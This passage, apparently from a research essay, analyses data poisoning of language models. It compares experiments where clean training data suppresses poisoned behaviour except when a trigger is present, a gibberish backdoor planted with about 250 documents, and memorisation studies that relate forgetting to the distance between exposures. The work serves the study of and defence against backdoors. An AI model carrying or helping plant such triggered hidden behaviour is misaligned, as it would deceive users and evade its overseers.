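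*Homeopathic Learning* reports an experiment in which clean data suppressed a poisoned behaviour on ordinary inputs but not on inputs containing a trigger. Fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, a model gave harmful answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples reduced this to between 3% and 6%, about the level of the original model. The researchers then attached a system prompt only to the reckless examples, as a trigger, and added the same clean data. Harmful answers stayed near 4% without the prompt but reached 49% to 54% with it. The prompt told the model to be evil, which could itself have raised the rate, but a meaningless tag used as the trigger still gave 39% to 44% with 6,000 poisoned examples.

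### Text that a larger corpus dilutes

Research on memorisation seems to contradict the near-constant poison count. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions between 1 and 256 times each. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when trained on the larger corpus, on nearly every measure. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

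The result rules out a strict count law for these texts, but it doesn't establish a fraction law. If only relative frequency mattered, a text would need five times as many copies in the larger corpus to be remembered equally well. But a text would also be remembered less well at an equal number of copies if the number needed grew more slowly, for example as n^0.3, which would require only 1.6 times as many copies.

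Part of the conflict disappears once one compares how far apart the exposures were.

| Runs at one model size | Exposures | Average text between exposures | Effect of more clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 24 to 96 million tokens | little or none |
| Souly and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | 250 | 80 to 320 million tokens | little or none |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | up to 256 | at least 390 million tokens | weaker memorisation |

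The two teams therefore tested different ranges of distance. If clean training weakens a memory slowly, its effect should be small at the shorter distances and visible at the longer ones. The two largest models of Souly and colleagues, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fit this pattern less well. Their poisoned documents were about 560 million and 1 billion tokens apart, and the attack still worked. The models' size may have helped the attack, because Wei and colleagues found that their larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. But the 7-billion-parameter model was no larger than the model in the last row of the table, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

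The timing of exposures also suggests that forgetting depends on how much training follows. In six further runs with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. The final model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter, which were followed by 75 billion tokens of other text. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. The Pythia experiments tracked the slow decay over only a few billion tokens, so their results are compatible with complete forgetting over more than ten times as many.

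Strings and behaviours also differ in what a model has to retain. To reproduce a biography, it must store a particular birthplace, university and e-mail address. The gibberish backdoor requires only an association between a trigger and noise, which all 250 documents reinforce even though their random text differs. The two teams' measurements also differ in sensitivity. Wei and colleagues often measured loss or the choice between candidate answers, which can register a slight weakening. The backdoor test is less sensitive, because an attack that raises perplexity by more than 200 could lose much of its strength and still pass the threshold of 50.

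Finally, most of the inserted texts resembled ordinary web text that trained the model towards other continuations. Many web pages, for example, contain sentences that begin with a person's name and go on to mention a university, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The trigger for the gibberish attack resembled little or nothing in the corpus, so additional clean text did almost nothing to counteract it. This is an inference, since Wei and colleagues did not vary how much the inserted texts resembled the corpus, but it is consistent with the failure of the DNA trigger, which failed because its last block was so common.

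The evidence favours views in which the effect of clean data depends on whether it bears on the trigger. The one-pass calculation under uniform stability allows for this, because later steps need not undo a change in a direction that clean examples don't use. The feature-based view also explains how clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, by ruling out other readings of the poison. No upper bound on influence can predict that effect. A threshold set only by the poison fraction fits the fine-tuning runs badly, and one set only by the number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is, fits the memorisation results just as badly. To find where the threshold switches between depending on the number and depending on the fraction, someone would have to plant the same backdoor in models of one size while increasing the distance between poisoned documents from 300 million tokens to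 several billion.
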